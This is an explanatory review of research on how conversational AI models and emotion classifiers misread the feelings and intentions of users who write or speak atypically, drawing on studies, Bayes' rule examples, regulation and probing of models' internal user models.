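# How conversational AI models misread the mental states of users with atypical communication

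## What does it mean for an assistant to misread a user?

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. Each reply depends partly on a guess about what the user wants, how they feel and whether they are joking. This guess can be wrong for anyone, but there are reasons to suspect that it is wrong more often for people who write or speak differently from most of the text the models learned from, including many autistic people, people writing in a second language, speakers of dialects and people with speech impairments. Few researchers have tested this directly.

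Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document, reads it, and types "No. Do it again." The user may be annoyed, in which case a brief apology and a question about what went wrong would fit. Or they may write that way to everybody and mean it as a plain instruction, in which case the best reply is a new summary with no remark about their mood. After a long run of jokes, the same words could be sarcasm, with the user playing a tyrannical boss, and a solemn apology would be out of place. If the document is a letter from a hospital, the user may be in distress, and a gentle question would matter more than the summary.

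Real conversations contain messages much like this one. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. One user asked for a watch shop's Instagram bio, replied "SHORTER" to the result, and marked it as dissatisfying. The capitals were probably a habit rather than shouting, since the user's first request was in capitals too. A Japanese user flatly contradicted the assistant, saying that the programme in question was the one on television now, but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

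A mental-state inference is an assistant's guess, stated or implicit, about what a user feels, wants, believes or means. The assistant bases this guess on cues, which are features of the message that serve as evidence of a mental state. In "No. Do it again.", the likely cues are the shortness, the full stop after "No" and the missing "please".

A system can misread a user in two ways. In a false alarm, it infers a state the user is not in. In one of the ChatGPT conversations, a user who had received an answer about programming a search function replied with only a line of code. Given the answer and the reply together, the language model GPT-5.1 classed the reply as dissatisfied, though the user had not reported dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues suspect that the jump in topic misled the model. In a miss, the system fails to infer a state the user is in. Another user asked for "10 more"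 unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". This user was dissatisfied, but a detector that looks for changes between consecutive messages scored the second request as normal because it was so similar to the first.

### Feeling, expression and perception

Judging whether an inference is wrong requires a right answer to compare it with, and two kinds of label could serve as one. A self-report label is the writer's own statement of what they felt or meant. An observer label is another person's or a model's judgement of the same thing. The two often disagree, partly because what a person feels, what they choose to express and what a reader perceives can all differ.

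Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured the emotions people felt, the emotions they expressed and the emotions readers perceived. They collected 7,200 social media posts from people who named both the emotion an event had caused in them and the emotion they had put into the post about it. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about a tenth of the posts. This mismatch was rare in posts expressing joy (2%) and most common in posts expressing disgust (15%), and people tended to leave out negative feelings without adding new ones. Readers then tried to reconstruct the author's answers for 1,440 of the posts. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with false alarms and misses, individual readers matched the author's expressed emotion at .47 and each other at .57.

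So readers can share a picture of a writer that the writer would not recognise, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A model trained on observers' labels learns how people come across. These writers were native English speakers in the UK and Ireland, and the gap between them and their readers existed even without a second language or a different neurology.

Self-report labels also have a problem, because people's ratings of their own feelings can depend on when they give them. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared speakers' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings in two collections of recorded speech. In one, people gave unscripted monologues and rated their feelings straight afterwards. Speakers and observers did not agree at all on how calm or excited the speakers were (−.04, where 1 is perfect agreement),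 and agreed modestly on how positive or negative the speakers felt (.30). In the other, speakers acted out conversations and rated themselves after watching the recordings, and agreement was higher (.56 and .78, respectively). El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing, which is plausible because people who watch recordings of themselves are judging partly as observers.

No one can check a self-report from outside, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concede in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They still treat the writer's own answer as the standard, and it is hard to see what else could be the standard for a question about someone's feelings. Their examples show that the text alone may reveal little about what the writer felt. "I love morning classes" can express real pleasure or weary sarcasm. Some writers in the study reported feeling "neutral" about posts with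 plainly emotional wording, so even a strong cue can appear without a matching emotion.

### Where the guessing happens

Much of an assistant's guessing about a user's mind happens in ordinary replies. "That sounds frustrating" is a claim about the user's mental state, even if it reads as politeness. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) counted such claims in 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. An automatic labeller, checked against two trained coders, marked each reply that attributed a mental state to the user. It counted statements that the user had found something helpful, but not instructions to click a button. Between 72% and 78% of replies contained at least one attribution, with the higher figure for replies to users who had just treated the assistant as having a mind of its own. The share was 17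 percentage points higher in conversations about personal guidance than in ordinary use.

No real users took part, and the opening messages came from a collection designed to test for intimacy and dependence, so the rate in everyday use may well be lower. Yan and colleagues also did not measure whether the attributions were correct. Their count does show that these models' replies routinely include guesses about the user's state.

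An assistant's user model is the picture of the user that it forms and acts on, often without putting it into words. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for one such picture inside six fairly small open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In each test message, a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The opening clause shows whether they want recognition or criticism, and the closing words are identical in both versions. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity just before the reply could tell the two wishes apart without error in all six models, even for phrasings that were not in its training data.

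The replies were less impressive. When users wanted recognition, three of the models gave it only 57% to 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three gave recognition 82% to 93% of the time. When Kwon pushed the internal activity of one of the weaker models towards "recognition", its score rose from 65% to 98%. The information about what the user wanted was already in the model, but its replies had not used it. A reply that misses the point therefore does not prove that the model made a wrong inference, since it may have the right one available and still default to its usual kind of reply. The two failures feel the same to the user. It is harder to establish whether the largest commercial assistants behave like this, because outsiders cannot inspect them in the same way.

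Classifiers separate from the assistant also make guesses about users. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, runs one on Claude.ai to detect when a user might need support over suicide or self-harm. It describes the classifier as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. The classifier also flags fiction on those themes, so a novelist can set it off. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the banner that then appears comes from a separate detection system and not directly from Claude, so the banner and the reply beneath it can rest on different guesses about the same person. Anthropic says it would rather offer support nobody needs than miss someone who could use it, so it accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

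A classifier can also change which model answers, which is called safety routing. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. An inference may also outlast the conversation it came from, since OpenAI has a model write short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs for use in rare, high-risk cases.

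Some detectors are simpler and do less. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's coding assistant searched users' messages for swear words, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and logged any match as negativity. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the code, told the magazine that the signal did not change the assistant's replies and was used only to track whether users were getting more frustrated from one release to the next. Because the detector relied only on a list of cues, it would flag a cheerful user who swears out of habit and miss a polite user who has run out of patience.

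Finally, people use language models to judge writing by someone outside the conversation. Li and colleagues, for example, had five models label the emotions in other people's posts. An employer could have a model sort application letters, and a school could have one mark essays. In these cases the writer has no chance to object to a misreading, whereas a user who is wrongly told "I can tell you're upset" can reply that they are not.

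### Who communicates atypically, and compared with whom

Atypical communication here means writing or speaking that differs from the style most common in a model's training data. The term describes a mismatch and does not imply a defect in the speaker.

The mismatch is perhaps most familiar for autistic people. Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) describe *NeuroBridge*, a project that teaches non-autistic people about autistic communication. They list a direct style, literal language and sparing use of social cues as common traits, but warn that these do not apply to every autistic person. For example, someone who says "I don't like your idea at all" may intend a neutral opinion, but the listener may hear a harsh attack. Haroon and colleagues treat such failures as mutual, a view known as the double empathy problem.

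L2 writers, who write in a language they learned after their first (L1), range from beginners to professional authors. Some carry over politeness habits from their L1, so their requests sound blunter or more apologetic than they intend. Dialect speakers follow grammatical rules as regular as those of the standard language. Many switch between their dialect and the standard language depending on whom they are talking to, so an assistant may receive both from the same person on the same day.

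Some users also differ in how they physically produce speech. People who stutter repeat sounds, prolong them or get stuck on them, and the amount can vary with the day or the listener. Stuttering usually doesn't show in writing. Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, for instance after a stroke or with cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. It ranges from a slight slur to speech that strangers cannot follow. Some people speak through a device, choosing letters, words or symbols by hand or with their eyes. Because each word can take real effort, their messages may be very short even when they aren't irritated, though some people prepare long, careful messages in advance. These groups also overlap, and an autistic person may well be writing in a second language.

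Which style counts as the majority depends on the model's training and its task. A way of typing that is ordinary among Poles, for example, can be unusual for a system that developers tuned on something else. In Saito and colleagues' data, a dissatisfied Polish user typed without the accents that the assistant's replies contained, as people often do in such languages, and then repeated a request almost word for word. The detector failed to flag the dissatisfaction, and Saito and colleagues name the missing accents as one possible reason. Comparing a message with the user's previous one had helped their detectors find dissatisfaction in English, but that advantage was not evident in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. With between 6 and 26 conversations per language, the difference could be due to chance.

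### Misreading, stereotyping and harsh judgement

An assistant misreads a user when it gets that person's mental state at a particular moment wrong, for example by inferring that a user who wrote "No. Do it again." is angry when they are calm. Misreading differs from stereotyping, which applies a belief about a group to one of its members, as when an assistant learns that a user is autistic and assumes they would rather skip a party, though they have said nothing about parties. It also differs from harsh judgement, in which a model rates a letter as less competent or less friendly because of how it is written, without necessarily forming a view of what the writer was feeling.

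In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), human raters judged emails by L2 writers of Japanese more harshly than emails by L1 writers on all three scales. They scored the L2 emails 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status (roughly, how competent and well placed the writer seems) and 0.49 lower for solidarity (roughly, how likeable the writer seems). The lower fluency scores are unsurprising, but the lower solidarity scores are more troubling because shaky grammar is not evidence of an unpleasant character. The raters did not score learners differently according to their first language, so the penalty seems to apply to non-native writing in general rather than to a particular nationality. The study's scores do not measure whether raters mistook calm writers for angry ones.

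The three can lead to one another. A reader who believes autistic people are cold will find coldness in a short message, and may then rate the writer lower for it. But each can also occur alone. A model could correctly infer that an applicant writing in a second language is anxious, and still rate the letter as unprofessional.

The distinction between misreading, stereotyping and harsh judgement matters most in study design, because each requires a different comparison. To find misreading, researchers need to compare the model's guess with the writer's self-report. To find stereotyping, they can keep the message fixed and change only the information the model gets about the writer's group. To find harsh judgement, they can compare a model's ratings of texts that have the same content in different styles. The last two designs are much easier to run because researchers don't have to ask the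 writer anything. This helps explain why research on autistic people, L2 writers and dialect speakers so often measures stereotypes or ratings rather than misreading.

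## How well can anyone's feelings be read from their words?

Even users who write in the majority style are hard to read. If an assistant misjudged half of its autistic users, that alone would not show bias, because it might misjudge half of everyone else too. A comparison between groups therefore needs a baseline, and the most useful studies for this are those in which the writers themselves reported what they felt.

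### Reading strangers' posts

Li and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States. The users selected every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then tried to guess the writer's selections. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models of the GPT-4 generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same posts and nearly the same instructions.

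The main score was again F1, which combines precision (the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the reader found). The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose authors marked 20 posts as joyful, and a reader marked 25 as joyful and was right about 10 of them. Precision is 10/25, or .40, recall is 10/20, or .50, and F1 is .44. A reader who marked every post as joyful would have perfect recall but poor precision, and F1 would stay low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so grief counts as much as joy even though few posts express grief.

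| Who read the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |
| People similar to the author | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| People dissimilar to the author | .36 | .24 | .28 |

The models did better than both groups of people, but only because they missed fewer emotions. When they named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than the similar readers. Averaged across emotions, the author had not chosen about six in ten of the models' labels, so an assistant that told users such guesses would often be wrong. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

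These scores partly reflect how demanding the test was. Readers had 28 labels to choose from, so picking "joy" where the author picked "excitement" counted as an error, though it would bother few users. More than half of the posts also included images, so the test didn't measure only how well readers interpret words. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

The posts that everyone read correctly tended to name the feeling, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". The difficult ones often contained no strong cue to the feeling. One author introduced a ringneck dove called Toki, added a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other difficult posts came from Reddit discussions, and the readers hadn't seen the rest of the thread.

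How much does the missing context matter? Bagdon and colleagues had both authors and readers describe the event behind each post, and compared the descriptions. In the quarter of posts where the descriptions differed most, readers recovered the author's expressed emotion with an F1 of .34. In the quarter where they were most alike, the figure was .61. Clearly written posts would make both tasks easier, so this doesn't show by itself that knowing the event helps. But Bagdon and colleagues also trained a small model on authors' own labels, and its score rose from .51 to .60 when they gave it the author's description of the event in place of the text of the post. (They used only six emotions, so their scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues.)

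An assistant is sometimes in a better position than these readers, because a user may explain the whole situation before asking for help, but it may also get only a one-word message such as "SHORTER".

### Guessing what a user thinks of a reply

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with recent models. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 language models about tasks they chose. As they chatted, they wrote notes on why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. The assistant never saw these notes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then read the conversations and tried to guess the contents of the notes. When guessing a reaction, they could also see the user's next message, if there was one.

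A language model then rated how closely each guess matched the note, from 1 (no match) to 5. The three models averaged 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, both between "minimal" and "partial" overlap.

One user wanted a quick meal to prepare before going to the gym. The assistant suggested bowls with microwaveable rice, and the user replied that they had no microwave and asked for other ideas. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user's private note praised how detailed and organised the answer was. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan, got one padded with nutrition advice, and then asked for a five-day diet. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred satisfaction, but the user had written, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." In both cases the model judged the user's satisfaction with the previous answer from their next request.

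The low average scores probably overstate how bad the models are. In one failure that Jin and colleagues describe, a user getting help with time management mentioned that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the user wanted advice on handling the interruptions. The user explained in a note that they had felt close to a solution, then remembered another big obstacle and shared it so that the plan would fit them better. The guess scored 1 out of 5, but both accounts could be true, and an assistant acting on the guess would probably have been helpful.

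There is better evidence that users leave a lot out. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations, so even a perfect reader of the messages would have missed much of it. The notes also helped the three models predict the user's next message, raising their scores from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point similarity scale. This is some reassurance about self-report labels, though Jin and colleagues point out that writing down a reaction can also sharpen it.

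Saito and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a message shows that the user disliked the last reply. Their main data were 824 English messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations. They labeled a message as dissatisfied if the user had marked the reply before it as dissatisfying, and 17.8% of the messages received this label. The label therefore reflects the user's opinion of the reply, which the message itself may not show.

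They report AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. A detector gives each message a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a message is flagged. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more misses. AUPRC summarises precision across all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that scores messages at random gets roughly the share of dissatisfied messages in the data, here 17.8%.

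GPT-5.1 reached about 26% when given only the user's message. This is better than chance, but too low to justify an assistant apologising every time the detector fires. Adding the preceding reply lowered its score to around 20% and led to false alarms such as the one over the line of code. Two much smaller models trained on the same kind of data did better from the message alone, at 31% and 33%.

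Another approach was to detect dissatisfied messages as anomalies. One such method's score rose from 20% to 33% when it was also given the user's previous message. The dissatisfied messages that this comparison helped detect averaged 10 words, against 28 for those that were easy to detect anyway, and differed more in style from the message before. One user asked how to uninstall a program and, after a general answer, wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". Comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones is attractive for people whose ordinary style is unusual, but the previous message did not help GPT-5.1, and the analysis of style rests on just 54 messages.

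### Agreeing with observers is easier

A system can look much better at reading people's feelings when it is scored against observers' ratings instead of the speakers' own. El-Tawil and colleagues trained a speech model on observers' ratings of podcast recordings, then tested it on the unscripted monologues in their other data. Its estimates of how calm or excited the speakers were agreed moderately with new observers' ratings (.48) but barely with the speakers' own (.03). No other method they tried, including large language models reading the transcripts, matched the speakers' ratings much better.

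It was easier to judge how positive or negative people felt, and the best systems reached an agreement of about .34. Agreement rose to .8 for monologues about things that mattered a lot to the speaker, and fell to about zero for those about things that mattered little. Perhaps people show more of what they feel when they talk about something important to them. But the language model that achieved the .8 had also judged how much each monologue mattered to the speaker, so it would be good to repeat the test with people making that judgment.

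*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) reports a similar drop for a model that described people's emotions from images of them working with a robot. The model's descriptions had an average similarity of .86 to observers' descriptions and .69 to people's own reports. The two figures come from separate experiments, and participants reported their emotions only after the task, so part of the drop could have other causes.

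Experts may find a model's guess about a writer's emotion convincing even when it differs from what the writer reported. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders chose between the emotion a writer had reported and the one a language model had predicted. They picked the model's answer 43.7% of the time and the writer's 40.0%, partly because the model's labels were more specific and fitted textbook definitions better. The coders often disagreed, so the small preference for the model doesn't mean much. Still, the result is a problem for any company that checks its assistant's empathy by asking people to read transcripts.

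### Intended and perceived sarcasm

The literal meaning of a sarcastic message can be very different from what the writer feels. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy distinguish intended sarcasm, where the writer means a message sarcastically, from perceived sarcasm, where a reader takes it that way. Either can occur without the other.

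*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) counted a tweet as sarcastic if its author meant it that way. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, an explanation of why the first was sarcastic, and a version that made the same point sincerely. One user's tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had berated them there and accused them of lying about catching a flight, which nobody could work out from the tweet.

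Three readers judged each tweet, and their majority verdict matched the authors' labels with an F1 of .616. The best detectors of the time reached .874 on older collections but no more than .364 on this one. Oprea and Magdy suggest that the older collections were biased or too obvious. Researchers had built them by searching for hashtags such as #sarcasm or by asking third parties for labels, and these methods favour particular kinds of sarcasm. The two methods can also produce conflicting labels. In one older collection, readers who saw the tweets without their sarcasm hashtags judged 58% of those that had carried one to be non-sarcastic. Readers from different countries also disagree about what is sarcastic, which could matter for speakers of different varieties of English.

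Those detectors are long out of date. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o achieved a macro F1 score of 67%, but the test used MUStARD++, a collection of clips from television shows. Annotators decided which lines were sarcastic, so the score measures how well the model agreed with an audience. We can't tell from it whether a newer model would have understood the tweet about the book signing.

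### The case against emotion recognition

Affective computing is the field that builds systems to recognise, interpret or simulate emotions. Its best-known critics have mostly written about faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that a person's face reveals which emotion they are feeling. They concentrated on the six emotions that researchers have studied most: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

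They argue that a scowl must meet four criteria to reveal anger. People must scowl reliably when they are angry. The scowl must be specific to anger, so people don't also scowl when confused or concentrating. The pattern must hold across situations and cultures. Finally, the inference must be valid, meaning that the person really is angry. Researchers have hardly tested this last criterion because there is no agreed way to establish that someone is angry.

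Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for a scowl to show that someone is angry, because its meaning depends too much on context. They recommend calling a scowl a scowl unless the evidence supports calling it an expression of anger. The equivalent for an assistant would be to note that a message is short without concluding that the user is annoyed.

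The specificity problem is easiest to see with numbers. Barrett and colleagues describe reading an emotion from a face as a reverse inference: the observer has the expression and wants the probability of the emotion. Bayes' rule gives that probability, and it works the same way for curt messages. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of users are annoyed at a given moment, that 60% of annoyed users write curtly, and that 20% of the others do too. Then:

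P(annoyed | curt) = (.6 × .1) / (.6 × .1 + .2 × .9) = .06 / .24 = .25

Annoyed users are three times as likely as other users to be curt, so curtness is evidence of annoyance. But three out of four curt messages come from users who are not annoyed, so an assistant that took every curt message as a sign of annoyance and apologised would be wrong most of the time.

Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey focus on what designers count as an emotion. In *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (2019), they point out that people tend to overlook the variety of methods used in computational analysis of emotion. A designer has to choose both a theory of emotion and something measurable to stand in for it. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their later paper of the same name sets out these theories and stand-ins and how AI systems combine them, and argues that the ethics of recognising emotion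 should play a larger part in debates about AI. The studies above show how much is left to the designer. Li and colleagues offered 28 labels, Bagdon and colleagues used six, and El-Tawil and colleagues placed people on two scales. The same person could be labelled "excited" in one system and "joyful" in another, and be given a pair of numbers in the third.

Barrett and colleagues note that a widely used task in autism research asks people to match photographs of eyes with words for mental states. They also note that treatment plans often teach autistic people to recognise standard facial expressions, and that this training carries over poorly to real life. If these expressions don't reliably show what someone feels, some of this teaching rests on a mistake. Os Keyes goes further in *Automating Autism* (2020), arguing that AI researchers often write about autistic people in dehumanising ways.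 Keyes argues that the usual approaches to fairness in AI miss this harm because they look at how benefits and errors are distributed. A system could be equally accurate for autistic and non-autistic users and still rest on a demeaning idea of autistic people.

### Do the objections apply to text?

Most of the problems with reading feelings from faces also apply to written words. Written cues are unreliable, since many of the writers described above felt or meant something that their words did not show. They are also not very specific. A repeated request came from a dissatisfied user in one of Saito and colleagues' conversations and from a contented user in another. There is less evidence on whether written cues generalise, because both studies of social media posts recruited in only a few English-speaking countries. Their validity is hard to test, because a writer's feelings are no easier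 to observe directly than those of someone who is scowling.

But words, unlike faces, can state a feeling and the reason for it. "I'm furious because you deleted my file" leaves little to infer. The posts that Li and colleagues' readers got right were often of this kind, and an assistant that limited itself to feelings users had stated would avoid much of the problem. It would still have to recognise sarcasm, and it would miss the feelings of people who don't put them into words. An assistant can also ask users how they feel, but asking after every short message would soon annoy them.

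Text lacks some of the evidence that a voice provides. On El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, a speech model scored .48 for agreement with observers about how calm or excited people were, while models that read transcripts scored .11. The transcript models did better on positive and negative feelings, scoring .62 to .64 against the speech model's .42. A text assistant may therefore be fairly good at detecting whether a user is pleased but very poor at detecting how calm or excited they are.

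Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that people are no better at it. Li and colleagues' models beat their human readers, and Bagdon and colleagues' trained model did slightly better than individual readers, though not significantly better than a vote of three. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 was roughly at human level on sentiment and emotional intensity but still struggled with sarcasm. If we let strangers on the internet guess at each other's feelings, it seems odd to hold a more accurate machine to a higher standard.

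This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people have an insight into text that machines lack. It is a weaker answer to Barrett and colleagues, who found that human observers also fail to infer emotions from faces reliably, because a model can outperform poor readers and still read poorly itself. The human readers in these experiments were also strangers looking at isolated posts, whereas a friend would have known about the book signing. Human errors also vary more. Li and colleagues found that models generally agreed with each other more than people did, so a style that misleads one assistant may well mislead the next.

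Some objections to emotion recognition systems would be stronger if the systems were more accurate. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, warns that such systems could help governments suppress dissidents and campaigns manipulate voters.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adopts part of this critique. Its preamble lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of systems that infer emotions, the same three problems that Barrett and colleagues found in research on faces. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

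The ban has little effect on systems that analyse text, however. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which means data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret it as having the same limit. Under the guidelines, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from the way a person types, but not one that analyses written text to determine its emotional tone. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article differently.

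On the Commission's reading, an employer may not use software that detects anger in employees' voices or typing rhythm, but the ban does not stop it from using an assistant that infers the same anger from the wording of their messages. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the guidelines say that the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions. Outside work and education, the Act classes biometric emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to start in August 2026, but left the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education in place.

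## Why would an unusual way of writing lead to a wrong reading?

The calculation above for curt messages used rates averaged over all users. An assistant that relies on such averages will misjudge someone who writes differently, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. Bayes' rule also shows how large the mistake can be for one person.

### One cue, two writers

The numbers in this example are invented. Users are frustrated in 15% of their turns. Typical users write tersely in 40% of their frustrated turns and in 5% of the others, so for them:

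P(frustrated | terse) = (.40 × .15) / (.40 × .15 + .05 × .85) = .06 / .1025 ≈ .59

Now take a user who is terse by habit, and writes that way in 70% of frustrated turns and 60% of the others. This person is frustrated exactly as often as everyone else, but the same cue means much less:

P(frustrated | terse) = (.70 × .15) / (.70 × .15 + .60 × .85) = .105 / .615 ≈ .17

An assistant that applied the typical rates to this user would estimate a 59% chance of frustration when the actual chance was 17%, barely above the 15% it could have assumed before reading the message. The estimates differ because the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of the cue in frustrated turns divided by its rate in other turns, is 8 for typical users and about 1.2 for this habitually terse user.

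Suppose the assistant apologises whenever frustration seems more likely than not. In 100 turns with a typical user, it would apologise about 10 times and be right 6 times. With the terse user, it would apologise about 62 times, and 51 of those would be false alarms. It would also miss less of the terse user's frustration (4 or 5 of 15 frustrated turns, against 9 for the typical user), so a developer who counted only misses would conclude that the terse user was better served.

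Some users stay polite when they are upset. Suppose all users are frustrated in 15% of their turns, and typical users write "please" or "thank you" in 20% of their frustrated turns and 60% of the others. When a typical user is polite, the chance of frustration falls to about 6%. For a user who is polite in 85% of frustrated turns and 90% of the others, it falls only to about 14%. If the assistant treats politeness as a sign that all is well, it will overlook about 13 of every 15 frustrated turns from this user, compared with 3 of every 15 from a typical user. These misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a polite user whose frustration goes unnoticed may just leave.

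All this assumes that an assistant does something like Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this on problems with exact answers, in which language models had to identify invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The models received the starting probabilities and the information needed to work out how likely each result was for each protein. When they answered without writing out any reasoning, their probabilities were far from correct. The newer models often picked the right protein but were too sure of it or not sure enough. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly numerical slips.

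*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revised their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models updated roughly as they should, and their errors came mainly from their initial expectations.

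The arithmetic is therefore probably not the main problem, at least for a model that reasons before it replies. Filbry and colleagues supplied the likelihoods, but an assistant isn't given the rate at which this particular user writes tersely when calm. It can calculate correctly and still get 59% because it used other people's rates.

### Where cues get their meaning

An assistant could learn these rates from its training text, from emotion labels or from people's ratings of its replies. There is good evidence that training can change how a model reads people, but it is an inference that any of these sources leads it to misread terseness.

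The most obvious possible cause is the training text. If most of the terse replies in it come from annoyed people, a model will learn to associate terseness with annoyance, and people who are terse for other reasons may be too few to change what it learns. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested something close to this. They trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on synthetic articles, forum threads and policy briefs about how people use AI. The texts for each copy described the same tasks and differed only in the users' usual motive. In one version, people mostly used AI to exploit others.

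Kumar and colleagues then gave the copies ordinary requests and had them judge the intention behind each one. The copy exposed to text about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband haggle over an engine part. The original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance in the relationship. The copy exposed to that text described the user as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage".

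This is causal evidence that descriptions of users in general change how a model reads an individual. The evidence is about motives rather than style, but the same design would work for style, using one set of documents in which terse writers are annoyed and a matched set in which they are calm.

A small amount of training text can change a model's picture of users. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' picture of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text alone. This is mildly encouraging for people with unusual styles, because a model might learn what their cues mean from relatively few examples. However, those documents stated users' motives outright, and people who write terse messages rarely mention that they are in a good mood.

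Emotion labels are a second possible source of wrong readings. If annotators mistake a terse writer for an angry one, a model trained on their labels learns the same mistake. This may be why the predictions of El-Tawil and colleagues' speech model agreed more closely with observers than with speakers. The effect of such labels on a general-purpose assistant, which also learns from many other kinds of data, is less clear.

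Developers also have people compare replies, then train the model further to make it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who would want an apology after typing "No. Do it again." may prefer an apologetic reply when someone else has typed it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, argue that this kind of training naturally leads models to form pictures of their users, because tailored replies earn better ratings. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it or compare raters who have different norms. The idea that raters pass on their own sense of what is curt or polite is therefore also an inference.

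### Reading the user model from inside

Part of an assistant's picture of its user can be read from its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes one such list and predicts something from it. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

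p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the activations, the w's are weights that researchers fit using labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. If a formula this simple can separate two kinds of text, the activations must already contain the difference in an accessible form. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separate true statements from false ones. They work best on the early to middle stages of processing, so a model that gives a wrong answer may, like Kwon's models, have had the right information at an earlier stage.

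In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people what the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, now a very old model, had inferred about them. They lacked a suitable collection of real conversations, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes identified these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy on synthetic conversations held back from training.

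Nineteen people then chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed its current estimates about them. After six turns, the dashboard matched their own answers about age, gender and education 78% of the time. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the probes had learned from text a language model wrote in imitation of, say, an older woman, and real people don't always write that way. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%), although 8 men and 11 women are too few to establish a difference.

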